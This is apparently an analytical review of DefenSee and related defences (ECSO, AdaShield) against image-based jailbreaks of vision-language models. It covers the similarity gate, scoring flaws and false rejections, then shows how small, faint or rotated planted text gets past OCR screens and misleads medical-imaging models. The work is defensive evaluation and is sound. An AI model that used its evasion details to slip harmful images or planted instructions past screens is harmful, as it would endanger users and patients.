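The harmful input combines a typed request that doesn't mention a crime with a phrase in the image that isn't a request on its own. The template puts both into plain text a few lines apart, which makes them easy to connect. In the published example, the target model refuses, cites the phrase and offers advice on improving security instead. It also mentions a black background, although the benchmark's typography images have black text on white. Either GPT-4o or the target model got the background color wrong, but the error didn't matter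 because the phrase was correct.

In another published example, the user asks for help with propaganda against a country. The refusal mentions armed people who appear in the picture but not in the typed request, so the image did affect the answer.

### Why DefenSee puts the image into words

Wang and colleagues took the idea of transcription from ECSO, a defence described in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). ECSO is based on two observations about VLMs.

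A model may refuse a harmful request sent as text alone but answer it when a picture comes with it. Gou and colleagues tested five VLMs on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need to answer the request. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, while all five came close to 100% without it.

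Models can often recognise a harmful answer even after writing it themselves. In one test, models classified 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the picture.

ECSO uses both observations:

1. The VLM answers the user's question about the image as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
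3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM describes the image in words, with the user's question in mind.
4. The VLM answers again from the question and the description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The VLSafe result doesn't by itself show that step 3 works, because the harm was in the typed request and the picture was irrelevant. MM-SafetyBench is a better test, since its harmful content is in the image. On eight of its categories, LLaVA-1.5-7B with ECSO answered 90.3% of the typography questions harmlessly, compared with 81.9% when the questions were typed and the model had no defence. If transcription only restored the model's refusals of text, ECSO should not have scored above 81.9%. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety reminder in step 4.

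Leaving the image in for step 4 also reduced the share of harmless answers, from 91.8% to 85.6% on VLSafe and by more on MM-SafetyBench. DefenSee's template contains only text, but Wang and colleagues write that the reasoning takes place "mainly" in text, so it is unclear whether the target model also receives the original image. If it does, DefenSee probably loses some of the benefit of transcription; otherwise, every screened user gets an answer based on descriptions.

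### AdaShield's defensive prompt

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image and adds a prompt, without generating a description of the image. The prompt instructs the target model to examine the image for harmful text or objects, consider the image and request together, say "I am sorry" if they are harmful, and otherwise carry out the request.

The exact wording of the prompt makes a big difference. Without any defence, MM-SafetyBench had an attack success rate of 83.6% on CogVLM. The full prompt reduced it to 16.1%, but a version that told the model to refrain from harmful requests without dictating a refusal phrase reduced it only to 74.7%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that includes "I am sorry", so a prompt that dictates this phrase is bound to do well. A separate check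 with GPT also found far fewer harmful answers with the full prompt, so the prompt works, but the team doesn't report that check for the weaker version.

The closing instruction to carry out safe requests preserves performance on ordinary tasks. Deleting it lowered CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, the general test of VLM abilities, from 45.9 to 14.3, and LLaVA's from 35.2 to 29.8. DefenSee's template ends with almost the same instruction, which also begins with "Instead". Read literally, this wording means the model should refuse and then carry out the request, though models seem to interpret it as intended.

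Prompts that help one model can make another less safe. Ren and colleagues tested SHIELD, which sorts each input into one of 45 categories and adds rules written for that category. On FigStep, SHIELD reduced LLaVA-1.5's jailbreak rate only from 66% to 62%. On a Qwen2 model, the rate rose from 66% to 86% and refusals fell from 21% to 9%. SHIELD's rules include permissions as well as prohibitions, and the permissions may have made the weaker Qwen2 model more likely to answer.

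### What DefenSee takes from each

| | ECSO | AdaShield | DefenSee |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it steps in | After a first answer that the VLM judges harmful | Before the answer, if a similarity check calls for it (adaptive version) | Before the answer, if a similarity check calls for it |
| What reads the image | The target model | The target model | GPT-4o and BLIP-2 |
| Form of the evidence | One description | The image itself | Several descriptions and the extracted text |
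| Response to harm | A second answer, under a reminder to be harmless | A fixed refusal | A fixed refusal |

If the model in ECSO wrongly judges its own answer harmful, the user still gets a second answer, based on the description of the image. Gou and colleagues also tried refusing outright at that point, which lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score slightly, from 30.6 to 30.0. The difference is small because the model rarely misjudged its answers to ordinary questions as harmful. DefenSee screens many more inputs, so it would probably gain more from a softer response.

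DefenSee still depends partly on the target model's own safety training, although Wang and colleagues criticise ECSO for this dependence and write that DefenSee avoids it. GPT-4o describes the pictures, so a target model with poor vision is less of a problem. But the target still decides whether to refuse, and Wang and colleagues describe the last step as activating the target's built-in safety mechanisms. An operator who doesn't trust the target's judgement could give the auditor prompt to GPT-4o instead and send the request on only if GPT-4o finds it harmless. The published tests don't include this version.

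### What a description leaves out

A short description can't include everything in a picture, and what matters depends on the question. In an example from Gou and colleagues, a user asks about the positions of two elephants. The VLM mentioned the positions when it had the question while writing the description, but left them out when it didn't, and the resulting answer was wrong.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. On MMBench, a test with ordinary questions about pictures, ECSO's self-check wrongly flagged 4.24% of ShareGPT4V's answers, and only those questions went through transcription. The model's overall score fell by 0.4 points with question-aware descriptions and by 0.7 points with general ones. If transcription caused the whole loss, it turned a net 9% of the flagged answers from right to wrong with question-aware descriptions (0.4 / 4.24) and 17%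 with general ones (0.7 / 4.24). The flagged questions may not be typical, but the loss among them is much larger than the drop in the overall score. LLaVA's score also fell by 0.4 points, although its self-check flagged only 1.23% of its answers, so its loss per flagged answer was even larger.

DefenSee asks GPT-4o for comprehensive and objective descriptions, and Wang and colleagues don't mention giving the model the user's question. Including the question would probably preserve more useful detail, but it would also let someone attempting a jailbreak influence the description.

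Descriptions are particularly bad at recording what is missing. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday questions whose danger becomes clear only from the picture. In one, a user shows their gear for a 60-kilometre bicycle ride and asks for suggestions, but the gear doesn't include a helmet. A description that accurately lists everything in the photograph would contain no sign of danger. Even when given the images, the best of 18 models pointed out the risk in only 57.2% of the unsafe cases.

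GPT-4o has its own safety training, so it might refuse to describe a violent or sexual picture, or might describe it only vaguely. The template would then contain an apology or a euphemism where the strongest evidence should be. A screen could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but DefenSee has no rule for this.

### Planted instructions in the description

DefenSee copies the text it reads from the image into the auditor prompt with only a short label. Planted text can also reach the prompt through the descriptions. In Gou and colleagues' examples, the VLM quotes the harmful phrase from the image word for word when it describes the picture. The model needs the quoted phrase to recognise a harmful request, but a planted instruction can reach it in the same way.

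Only the OCR slot identifies its contents as words from the image. The other two slots present theirs as a description and as further information, so a sentence that GPT-4o quotes there without quotation marks could look like part of the screen's own report. If the same words are in the heatmap and the cut-out, they may reach the target model three times.

GPT-4o might also follow the instruction instead of describing it. It could then omit the planted text or describe the image as harmless, and the target model could not detect the error. The smart-glasses tests from the section on reading text suggest that this risk varies greatly between models. Wang and colleagues allow any VLM to write the descriptions, so an operator who replaces GPT-4o should test the new model for this weakness.

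Marking every description as untrusted would be an easy improvement. In the document tests described in the section on labelling, markers around the extracted text were among the more effective defences, though they didn't stop every attack.

### The similarity gate

To save time and avoid refusing harmless requests, DefenSee screens only inputs that look suspicious next to its stored harmful and harmless examples. CLIP turns each input into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The gate calculates two scores:

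- s_mal = the highest similarity to any harmful example
- s_ben = 1 − the highest similarity to any harmless example

A high value of either score is suspicious. The thresholds are 0.72 for s_mal and 0.16 for s_ben, so an input exceeds the s_ben threshold if its similarity to every harmless example is below 0.84.

Wang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the one with the lowest sum of ASR and false rejection rate (FRR). This sum gives the two rates equal weight, which is a strong assumption. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, one percentage point of ASR is one successful attack, while one point of FRR is 99 refused harmless requests. Treating these as equally bad may be right for a very dangerous topic, but hardly for bad financial advice. The thresholds may also suit other inputs less well, because Wang and colleagues tuned them on harmful samples from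 MM-SafetyBench and harmless ones from MM-Vet, the same two benchmarks that provide DefenSee's main results.

The gate extends one in AdaShield's adaptive version, which stores known attacks with defensive prompts written for them. It adds the prompt stored with the most similar attack, or no prompt if the similarity is below 0.7. Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *Appendix For AdaShield* that raising this threshold preserved more of the model's usefulness but let more attacks succeed.

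### Two incompatible rules

Wang and colleagues give two conflicting rules for when DefenSee runs its screen. According to the main text, the screen runs if either score exceeds its threshold. According to Appendix B, it runs only if both scores reach their thresholds. The rules give different results when one score is above its threshold and the other is below.

| Input | s_mal | Highest harmless similarity | s_ben | Main text | Appendix B |
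|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles known attacks only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Runs | Runs |
| Resembles both sets | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Runs | Off |
| Resembles neither set | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Runs | Off |
| Resembles harmless examples only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Off | Off |

In the second row, 0.75 exceeds 0.72, which is enough under the main text's rule. But 0.10 is below 0.16, so under the appendix's rule the screen stays off and the target model answers without protection.

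The third row matters most for new attacks. The gate sends anything unfamiliar to the screen under the main text's rule but lets it through under the appendix's. Wang and colleagues describe the tuning with the appendix's rule, so an operator who used the published thresholds with the main text's rule might get quite different error rates.

### What the gate means for unfamiliar attacks

If the gate stays off, the quality of the heatmap, the text reader and the auditor prompt makes no difference. Let r be the share of attacks for which the gate opens. If those attacks are about as hard to stop as the rest, the overall success rate is

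ASR = r × ASR with the screen + (1 − r) × ASR without it

Suppose a new kind of attack succeeds 45% of the time without the screen and 2% with it, and the gate sends half of these attacks to the screen. The overall success rate is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 45%, or 23.5%. A perfect screen would reduce it only to 22.5%.

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be with a different gate, which switches on an extra safety step only when a small model detects a disguised harmful request. The detector caught nearly all requests with one kind of disguise but only 12–16% with another. For the second kind, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 49% without the extra step, 42% with the gate and 13% with the step always on. However, removing a gate can do as much harm as missing attacks, since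 leaving the step always on raised refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 77%, while with the gate they stayed at 11%.

AdaShield's published test of unfamiliar inputs is less demanding because only the topics were new. The attacks still used MM-SafetyBench's kinds of image and its formulaic typed prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues built the store of known attacks from one group of the benchmark's topics and tested it on another. When the store held only examples of ordinary crimes, the attack success rate on professional and political topics was 27.4%, compared with 18.9% when the examples came from those topics. In the reverse test, unfamiliar topics did not raise the attack success rate.

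Such prompts make an attack much easier to recognise. AdaShield scales the CLIP vectors of text and image to length 1 and then joins them, so the similarity of two inputs is the average of their text and image similarities. If the typed prompt is identical to a stored one, the text similarity is 1, and an image similarity of 0.4 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.7. An attack with a completely different prompt would need a much closer image match. Wang and colleagues don't specify how DefenSee combines the two vectors, but its harmful test inputs come from the same benchmark.

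CLIP may also be poorly suited to recognising new kinds of attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors on a kind of attack that was absent from their training data. Detectors that used vectors from FLAVA, a general image-and-text model similar in purpose to CLIP, did worse than those that used the target model's internal vectors. This suggests that general vectors capture what an input is about better than whether it is an attack. However, someone who rents the target model can't access its internal vectors.

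Prompt injections are probably the hardest case. An ordinary screenshot with an ordinary question and one planted line of text will resemble a harmless example overall, so both versions of DefenSee's rule would skip the screening. An operator could avoid this by running the text reader on every image and using the gate only for the two descriptions. A dedicated OCR engine takes a fraction of a second on a graphics card, and the operator could check its output for instructions before deciding whether to pay for GPT-4o.

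## How the combined pipeline performed in tests

Wang, Fok and Thing tested DefenSee on MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model that they call "Llava2". They attacked both models with all 5,040 samples of MM-SafetyBench and measured false rejections on MM-Vet, which has 218 harmless questions about images. For comparison, they ran the same tests without a defence, with ECSO, and with both versions of AdaShield. AdaShield-S adds one fixed prompt to every input, while AdaShield-A looks up a prompt written for similar attacks.

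The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4, typography | MiniGPT-4, picture | MiniGPT-4, both | LLaVA, typography | LLaVA, picture | LLaVA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.83 | 47.38 | 48.63 | 39.82 | 39.32 | 43.04 |
| ECSO | 41.52 | 45.45 | 42.14 | 36.01 | 36.01 | 33.27 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.82 | 11.37 | 9.82 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| AdaShield-A | 7.20 | 8.78 | 8.33 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
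| DefenSee | 1.70 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee clearly outperformed its rivals. On LLaVA there was almost nothing left to improve, because AdaShield's fixed prompt, which involves no image analysis, already reduced the success rate on typography to 0.12%. DefenSee's rate was 0.03%. Two scorers judged each of the 1,680 answers, so these rates correspond to 4 and 1 of the 3,360 verdicts.

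The name "Llava2" may refer to a LLaVA built on Llama 2, a language model that refuses readily. That would explain why a single prompt was enough.

### Two scores in one average

The main results average two measures of whether an attack succeeded. One is a keyword score, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no typical refusal phrase, and the other is a verdict from GPT-4o. The team also published a test of the separate modules using only the keyword score, so we can estimate the two measures separately.

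In 35 of the 39 combinations of category and image type, DefenSee's average of the keyword and GPT-4o rates on MiniGPT-4 is exactly half its keyword rate. For financial advice with typography, for example, the keyword rate is 13.77% and the average is 6.89%. GPT-4o must have found no successful attacks in those 35. (The paper doesn't name the target model in the module test, but with so many matches it was almost certainly MiniGPT-4.) The keyword rates for the three image types are 3.5%, 3.1% and 1.8%, and the GPT-4o rates are close to zero.

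The 1.70% figure is halfway between two quite different measurements, one from GPT-4o and one from a keyword search. If GPT-4o's labels are correct, DefenSee stopped nearly every attack, and the keyword search counted some safe answers as successful attacks. But GPT-4o may have labeled some harmful answers as safe.

There may be a similar gap in the undefended rates. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tested MiniGPT-v2, a later model in the same family as MiniGPT-4, on MM-SafetyBench for AdaShield, the keyword rate was 65.75% and a check with GPT gave 23.92%. Their average, about 45%, is close to DefenSee's undefended figure for MiniGPT-4. Typography and pictures also did about equally well against both of DefenSee's targets, which is odd because typography was 26 points more effective against LLaVA-1.5 in the benchmark's original tests. This might be because a keyword search counts any answer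 without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the model ignored the image and wrote something vague.

DefenSee's keyword list contains obvious phrases such as "I'm sorry", but also "Hello!", "As an", "avoid" and "It's important to note". A harmful answer containing the word "avoid" would count as a refusal. The team took most of the list from earlier work and added phrases it noticed during the evaluation. Phrases added after reading the answers may favour the defence that produced them.

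A defence can also put refusal phrases into answers that aren't refusals. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) audited three defences on eight models with 28,000 answers to harmless inputs. The keyword rule flagged 7,532 of them as refusals, while a language model's judgements implied about 138. Most of the wrongly flagged answers repeated safety language from the defence's own prompt. The errors didn't cancel out when the audit compared the defences, because they were concentrated in one that asks for a rationale along with the answer. DefenSee's auditor prompt is also full of safety language that a model could repeat.

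*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared keyword scoring with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Most values were near zero or negative.

They then built a sham defence by telling three models to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry". FigStep's keyword success rate fell to nearly zero. On MM-Vet, the share of answers counted as refusals rose from 0 to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of InternVL2, the strongest of the three, fell only slightly.

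### Questions about money, law and health

By the keyword score, 140 attacks on MM-SafetyBench succeeded against the full DefenSee pipeline. The five professional and political categories contain 42% of the queries but accounted for 104 of these successes, including 37 in financial advice. In the other eight categories, such as fraud and malware, 36 of 2,916 attacks succeeded, or 1.2%. DefenSee therefore appears to do better against plainly harmful requests than across the benchmark as a whole.

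However, the same categories also inflate the benefit of screening. They account for about 40% of the successful typography attacks on the undefended MiniGPT-4, so a good part of DefenSee's improvement there comes from refusing to give advice. One prompt that AdaShield-A generated explicitly tells the model to begin any answer to a financial question with "I am sorry" and offer no suggestions.

These categories also partly explain ECSO's poor results. With typography on MiniGPT-4, the attack success rates for financial, legal and health advice and for political lobbying are the same with ECSO as without a defence. ECSO changes an answer only if the target model classifies it as harmful, and the model presumably did not classify ordinary advice that way. For malware, ECSO reduced the rate from 55.68% to 34.09%.

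### Removing one module at a time

To test whether all three image analyses are useful, Wang, Fok and Thing removed each one in turn. They published percentages for every category. Multiplying these by the category sizes gives whole numbers of successful attacks, apart from rounding. The table adds up these counts, and its last column leaves out the five categories discussed above.

| Modules in use | Typography (of 1,680) | Picture (of 1,680) | Both (of 1,680) | All (of 5,040) | Eight plainly harmful categories (of 2,916) |
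|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 58 | 52 | 30 | 140 | 36 |
| Without the heatmap | 72 | 46 | 38 | 156 | 44 |
| Without foreground extraction | 51 | 37 | 38 | 126 | 34 |
| Without the text reader | 55 | 46 | 32 | 133 | 39 |

The paper's main text shows only the results for images that combine a picture with typography, where the full pipeline does best. Over the whole benchmark, the full pipeline does slightly worse than either the version without foreground extraction or the version without the text reader. On typography, where a text reader should matter most, 58 attacks succeeded with the text reader and 55 without it.

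These differences are too small to conclude that removing a module helps. If attacks succeeded independently in two versions of the pipeline, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 16 between totals of this size. The evidence of usefulness is strongest for the heatmap, since removing it raised the total from 140 to 156. But chance could also explain a difference of that size, and on pictures alone the pipeline did better without the heatmap.

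The appendix counts how often each version had the lowest success rate across the 39 combinations of category and image type. The full pipeline had the lowest rate in 21, compared with 19, 19 and 16 for the reduced versions. A tie at zero counts as a win for every tied version, and malware, with 44 queries, has the same weight as financial advice, with 167.

The paper's discussion also contains a small error. It attributes a rise in successful legal-advice attacks to removing the text reader, but in the table that rise is in the column without foreground extraction. Even if the two columns were swapped, the full pipeline would still have a higher total than both.

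The differences are most likely small because the modules overlap. When BLIP-2 is removed, the target model may still receive the words in the image, since GPT-4o can read them in the heatmap overlay, and in the cut-out if they remain there. An attack also has to get past the two remaining modules. The test therefore shows only that removing any one module barely changes the pipeline's performance on this benchmark, not how much each module would contribute on its own.

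### What the tests didn't compare

The most useful missing test would have GPT-4o describe the original image once, without a cut-out or heatmap, and pass that description to the target model with the same auditor prompt. If this simpler method did as well as DefenSee, the image analysis would be unnecessary, and most of the benefit would come from using a stronger model to read the picture.

Guo and colleagues tested a similar method with weaker models. Qwen2-VL-7B captioned each image, and a text-only language model then received the caption and the user's question. A refusal counted as a detection. On the typography images of MM-SafetyBench, adding the caption reduced the keyword-based attack success rate from 77.7% to 38.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.6% to 86.7% with the larger 70B version. With Qwen2.5 the rate barely changed, from 56.3% to 56.7%, partly because that model often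 refused without using any of the listed refusal phrases. These rates are far above DefenSee's, so a plain caption wasn't enough with any of these pairs of models. But the captions came from a much smaller model than GPT-4o, and the text-only models had no auditor prompt.

A second comparison would use the auditor prompt with the original image and no descriptions. AdaShield's fixed prompt is fairly close to this, and on LLaVA it left DefenSee almost no room for improvement. On MiniGPT-4, about 10% of attacks still succeeded against AdaShield's prompt, so the descriptions may matter more there. However, the two prompts are worded differently, and wording can greatly affect the results.

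Without such comparisons, it is easy to credit a screen with refusals that the target model would have made anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals by counting how often a guard blocked the input before the target model received it. They wrote harmful requests into images and sent them to InternVL3-8B behind two guards. With a guard that could process images, the system refused all 100 requests, 99 of which the guard had blocked. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91. That guard blocked none of the requests because it never received the text in the images, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

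The same method doesn't work directly on DefenSee because the target model makes every refusal. A tester would have to run the target with and without each part of the template, and also run each image analysis by itself. The published test always keeps at least two of DefenSee's three modules, so it doesn't cover the target with only one module or with none.

The models tested are also old. A test of DefenSee on newer models, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be more relevant to anyone considering a screen now. FigStep hardly works on those models even without a screen, so the test would need attacks that still succeed, such as the many-tiled images that Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used.

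The benchmark's 5,040 attack samples predate DefenSee by two years, so nobody designed them to get past it. An attacker who knew about DefenSee could tune images against it, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues tuned planted text against undefended models. Such an attacker might target the similarity gate, which is the easiest part to get past. The published success rates are best read as results against attackers who don't know the screen exists.

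The gate's thresholds were tuned on the same benchmarks used to test it, so both error rates would probably be higher on new data. The best of many threshold pairs does well partly by chance. Tuning on part of each benchmark and testing on the rest would have given a fairer estimate.

### How ECSO and AdaShield did in other tests

DefenSee's lead also depends on how well the team ran the rival methods. AdaShield's results and the undefended rates they are measured against vary widely between papers.

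*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested AdaShield on six models with MM-SafetyBench. The adaptive version reduced the average success rate from 22.2% to 2.0%, and the fixed prompt reduced it to 3.5%. On MiniGPT-4-7B, the adaptive version reduced the rate from 12.5% to 2.3%. In DefenSee's tests on a MiniGPT-4 model, the same defence reduced the rate from about 47% to about 8%. In AdaShield's own tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the keyword rate fell from 75.75% to 24.43% with the fixed prompt and to 15.22% with the adaptive version.

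The undefended rates for a single model differ just as much. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 27% of the time in *MMJ-Bench*, 87% by the keyword score of Guo and colleagues, and 72% in the benchmark's original tests. The prompts and the choice of samples may explain some of this difference, but much of it probably comes from the scoring. DefenSee's 1.70% therefore can't be compared with AdaShield's 2.0% from another paper.

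AdaShield did better than ECSO in DefenSee's tests, but that ranking can change. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested both defences on Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model, against a different kind of jailbreak. On its SafetyBench prompts, the attack succeeded in 53–59% of cases without a defence, depending on whether it used images, text or both. ECSO reduced this to 30–34%, and AdaShield only to 35–40%.

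ECSO did much better in its original tests than in DefenSee's, but later results are closer to DefenSee's. *GuardAlign* (2026), which compares defences on six models, describes ECSO's gains as marginal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that ECSO's measured benefit against disguised requests depends on whether the tester gives it the plain request behind the disguise. With the plain request, its largest benefit was 63 percentage points. When ECSO received only what a real attacker would send, the benefit in the same test was 3 points and could have been chance. Three of their seven tests still showed a benefit of 15 to 27 points under these realistic conditions.

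None of these comparisons includes DefenSee, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so all the evidence on how well it works comes from the team that built it.

### False rejections and delay

The table shows the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that each system refused, in percent, and the average time per input.

| Defence | FRR, MiniGPT-4 | FRR, LLaVA | Average time (seconds) |
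|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 5.15 |
| ECSO | 3.90 | 3.21 | over 15 |
| AdaShield-S | 19.04 | 30.28 | 5.23 |
| AdaShield-A | 13.07 | 28.21 | 5.27 |
| DefenSee | 12.16 | 13.76 | 6.68 |

On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee and AdaShield-A differ by only about two questions out of 218. On LLaVA, where the two had almost the same attack success rate, DefenSee refused half as many harmless questions. Its main advantage is therefore different on each model, with fewer successful attacks on MiniGPT-4 and fewer false rejections on LLaVA. (The appendix assigns the two sets of false rejection rates to the opposite models, so one of the tables must have the labels swapped.)

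The refusal rates for AdaShield-A are surprisingly high. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' own tests, it lowered the MM-Vet score of LLaVA-1.5-13B only from 36.8 to 36.3, which would be hard to achieve while refusing more than a quarter of the questions. On MiniGPT-v2, however, the fixed prompt reduced the attack success rate to 0% but also lowered the MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4. The adaptive version, with its similarity check, kept the score at 13.9.

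DefenSee has a similar gate, so its false rejection rate depends on two things. Ignoring refusals that the target would make anyway,

FRR = share of harmless inputs that the gate sends to the screen × share of those that the system refuses

If the system refuses 12% of harmless questions, the gate could be sending 12% of them to the screen and the system refusing all of those, which would be a problem with the judge. Or the gate could be sending 60% and the system refusing a fifth of those, which would be mostly a problem with the gate. The team doesn't report what share of harmless questions the gate sends to the screen or what share of those the system refuses.

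DefenSee refused 20–21% of the questions that need outside knowledge but only 5–6% of those that involve reading text. People often ask VLMs for facts about what a picture shows, so a service that gets many such questions could have a higher overall refusal rate.

DefenSee adds an average of 1.53 seconds per input, or 30%. ECSO takes longest because it may call the target model four times. However, the timing test used 50 harmless and 50 harmful inputs, and that mix can hide the delay for ordinary users, as AdaShield's timings for LLaVA show. Without a defence, a harmless question took 1.76 seconds and a harmful one 9.40, presumably because the harmful answers were long. With the fixed prompt, the times were 2.78 and 2.02 seconds. In an even mix, the average falls from 5.58 to 2.40 seconds, even though harmless questions take 58% longer.

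DefenSee's average could be misleading in the same way, because it too replaces long harmful answers with refusals. If the gate sends a harmless input to the screen, the user waits for the heatmap, the cut-out, the text reader and GPT-4o's descriptions, which probably takes well over 1.53 seconds. Otherwise, the delay should be close to zero. The operator also has to pay for the GPT-4o calls.

### When one image in 1,000 is harmful

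The tests used 5,040 attack samples and 218 harmless questions, but an ordinary service would receive far more harmless images than attacks. If a service received 100,000 images, 100 of them harmful, and the MiniGPT-4 results applied, about 47 of the 100 attacks would succeed without a defence. The table shows what each defence would change.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attacks prevented | Harmless requests refused | Refused per attack prevented |
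|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSO | 43.0 | 4.2 | 3,896 | about 920 |
| AdaShield-S | 10.3 | 36.9 | 19,021 | about 515 |
| AdaShield-A | 8.1 | 39.2 | 13,057 | about 333 |
| DefenSee | 1.4 | 45.9 | 12,148 | about 265 |

DefenSee has the best ratio of the four, but it would still refuse about 265 harmless requests for each attack it prevented. Even if every failed attack ended in a refusal, only 1 in 124 refusals would be of a harmful request. The false rejection rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.1% for harmful requests to make up half of all refusals.

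The benchmark counts every attack equally, but whether preventing one attack justifies 265 refusals depends on how dangerous that attack is.

An operator could refuse fewer harmless requests by running a slower, more careful check on the images DefenSee flags, which would be about 12,250 of the 100,000 in this example. If that check cleared 95% of the harmless requests and stopped 95% of the harmful ones, about 607 harmless requests would still be refused, and about 6 attacks would reach the target model. Some of those 6 would succeed, depending on how the model answered.

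## Hidden cues that the model reads and the screen misses

Wang and colleagues intend DefenSee's image analysis to reduce the effect of "hidden manipulations", but none of their test images hides its text. Whether a hidden cue gets past the screen and affects the target model depends on what each of them extracts from the image.

### The coverage condition

A screen that covers text in images must read everything the target model reads, from the same pixels. It can miss text because its text reader is weaker than the model, or because it receives a different copy of the image, such as a smaller one.

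Average reading accuracy isn't enough to check this. Suppose a tester puts a harmless code word in each of 100 images, once in clear print and once in faint print, and asks both readers for the word. The table gives invented results.

| Who reads the word | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 20 |
| Only the screen | 10 | 2 |
| Only the target model | 5 | 15 |
| Neither | 5 | 63 |

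The target model reads 85 of the clear words but only 35 of the faint ones, so faint print is a much less reliable way to get text to it. But the number of words that only the target model reads rises from 5 to 15. With even fainter print, neither reader would find anything, and that number would fall to zero. The most dangerous text is therefore faint enough for the screen to miss but clear enough for the target model to read, and a tester has to compare what the two read in each image.

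Few published studies test whether a screen misses cues that the target model reads. Most of the tests below had no OCR screen, so they measure only what a target model can read.

### Small, faint and rotated text

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their jailbreak text on four models, varying its size and appearance and using no OCR screen. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
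|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels, size test | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 pixels, appearance test | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Same, low contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Same, rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Same, blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |

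The two plain 20-pixel rows differ by up to 4.8 points, so smaller differences mean little. Low contrast therefore had no clear effect. Text size matters mainly below 10 pixels, and the cut-off depends on the model. If an OCR engine missed all text below 10 pixels, 8-pixel text could go undetected and still work almost as well on Mistral as large print.

Rotation had a big effect on three of the models. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but the attack's success rate against it more than halved. A text reader that expects horizontal lines might miss even more of the rotated text than the models do, which would widen the gap between them even though the attack is weaker.

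Faint text has also misled models reading medical images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, adding instructions to report the organ as healthy. Some instructions were in the typed prompt, and others were written into the image in plain, tiny or low-contrast lettering. The table shows how often each model missed the lesion.

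| Model | No planted instruction (%) | With planted instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

On GPT-4o and Reka Core, the tiny and low-contrast versions of the planted instruction did about as much harm as the plain one. Low contrast lowered the miss rate from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on the other Claude model. Claude 3 Opus missed more than 14% of lesions even with no planted instruction, so it probably couldn't read the faint text. The team didn't test an OCR screen, so we don't know whether one would have found the text.

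In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added a false statement that there was no bleeding to ten surgical video clips with visible bleeding. The statement appeared as a normal overlay, in much smaller letters, or in the style of a reading from an operating-room device. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

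| Model | No planted text | Normal overlay | Small letters | Device reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 57 | 83 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 77 | 87 | 93 |
| o4-mini-high | 80 | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | 42 | 88 | 58 |

With ten clips, each clip accounts for ten points. Still, on OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the device reading did as much damage as the normal overlay. An OCR engine could probably transcribe the device reading, but whatever judges the transcript might take it for a genuine one. So the screen must meet the coverage condition, but doing so doesn't guarantee that it recognises an attack.

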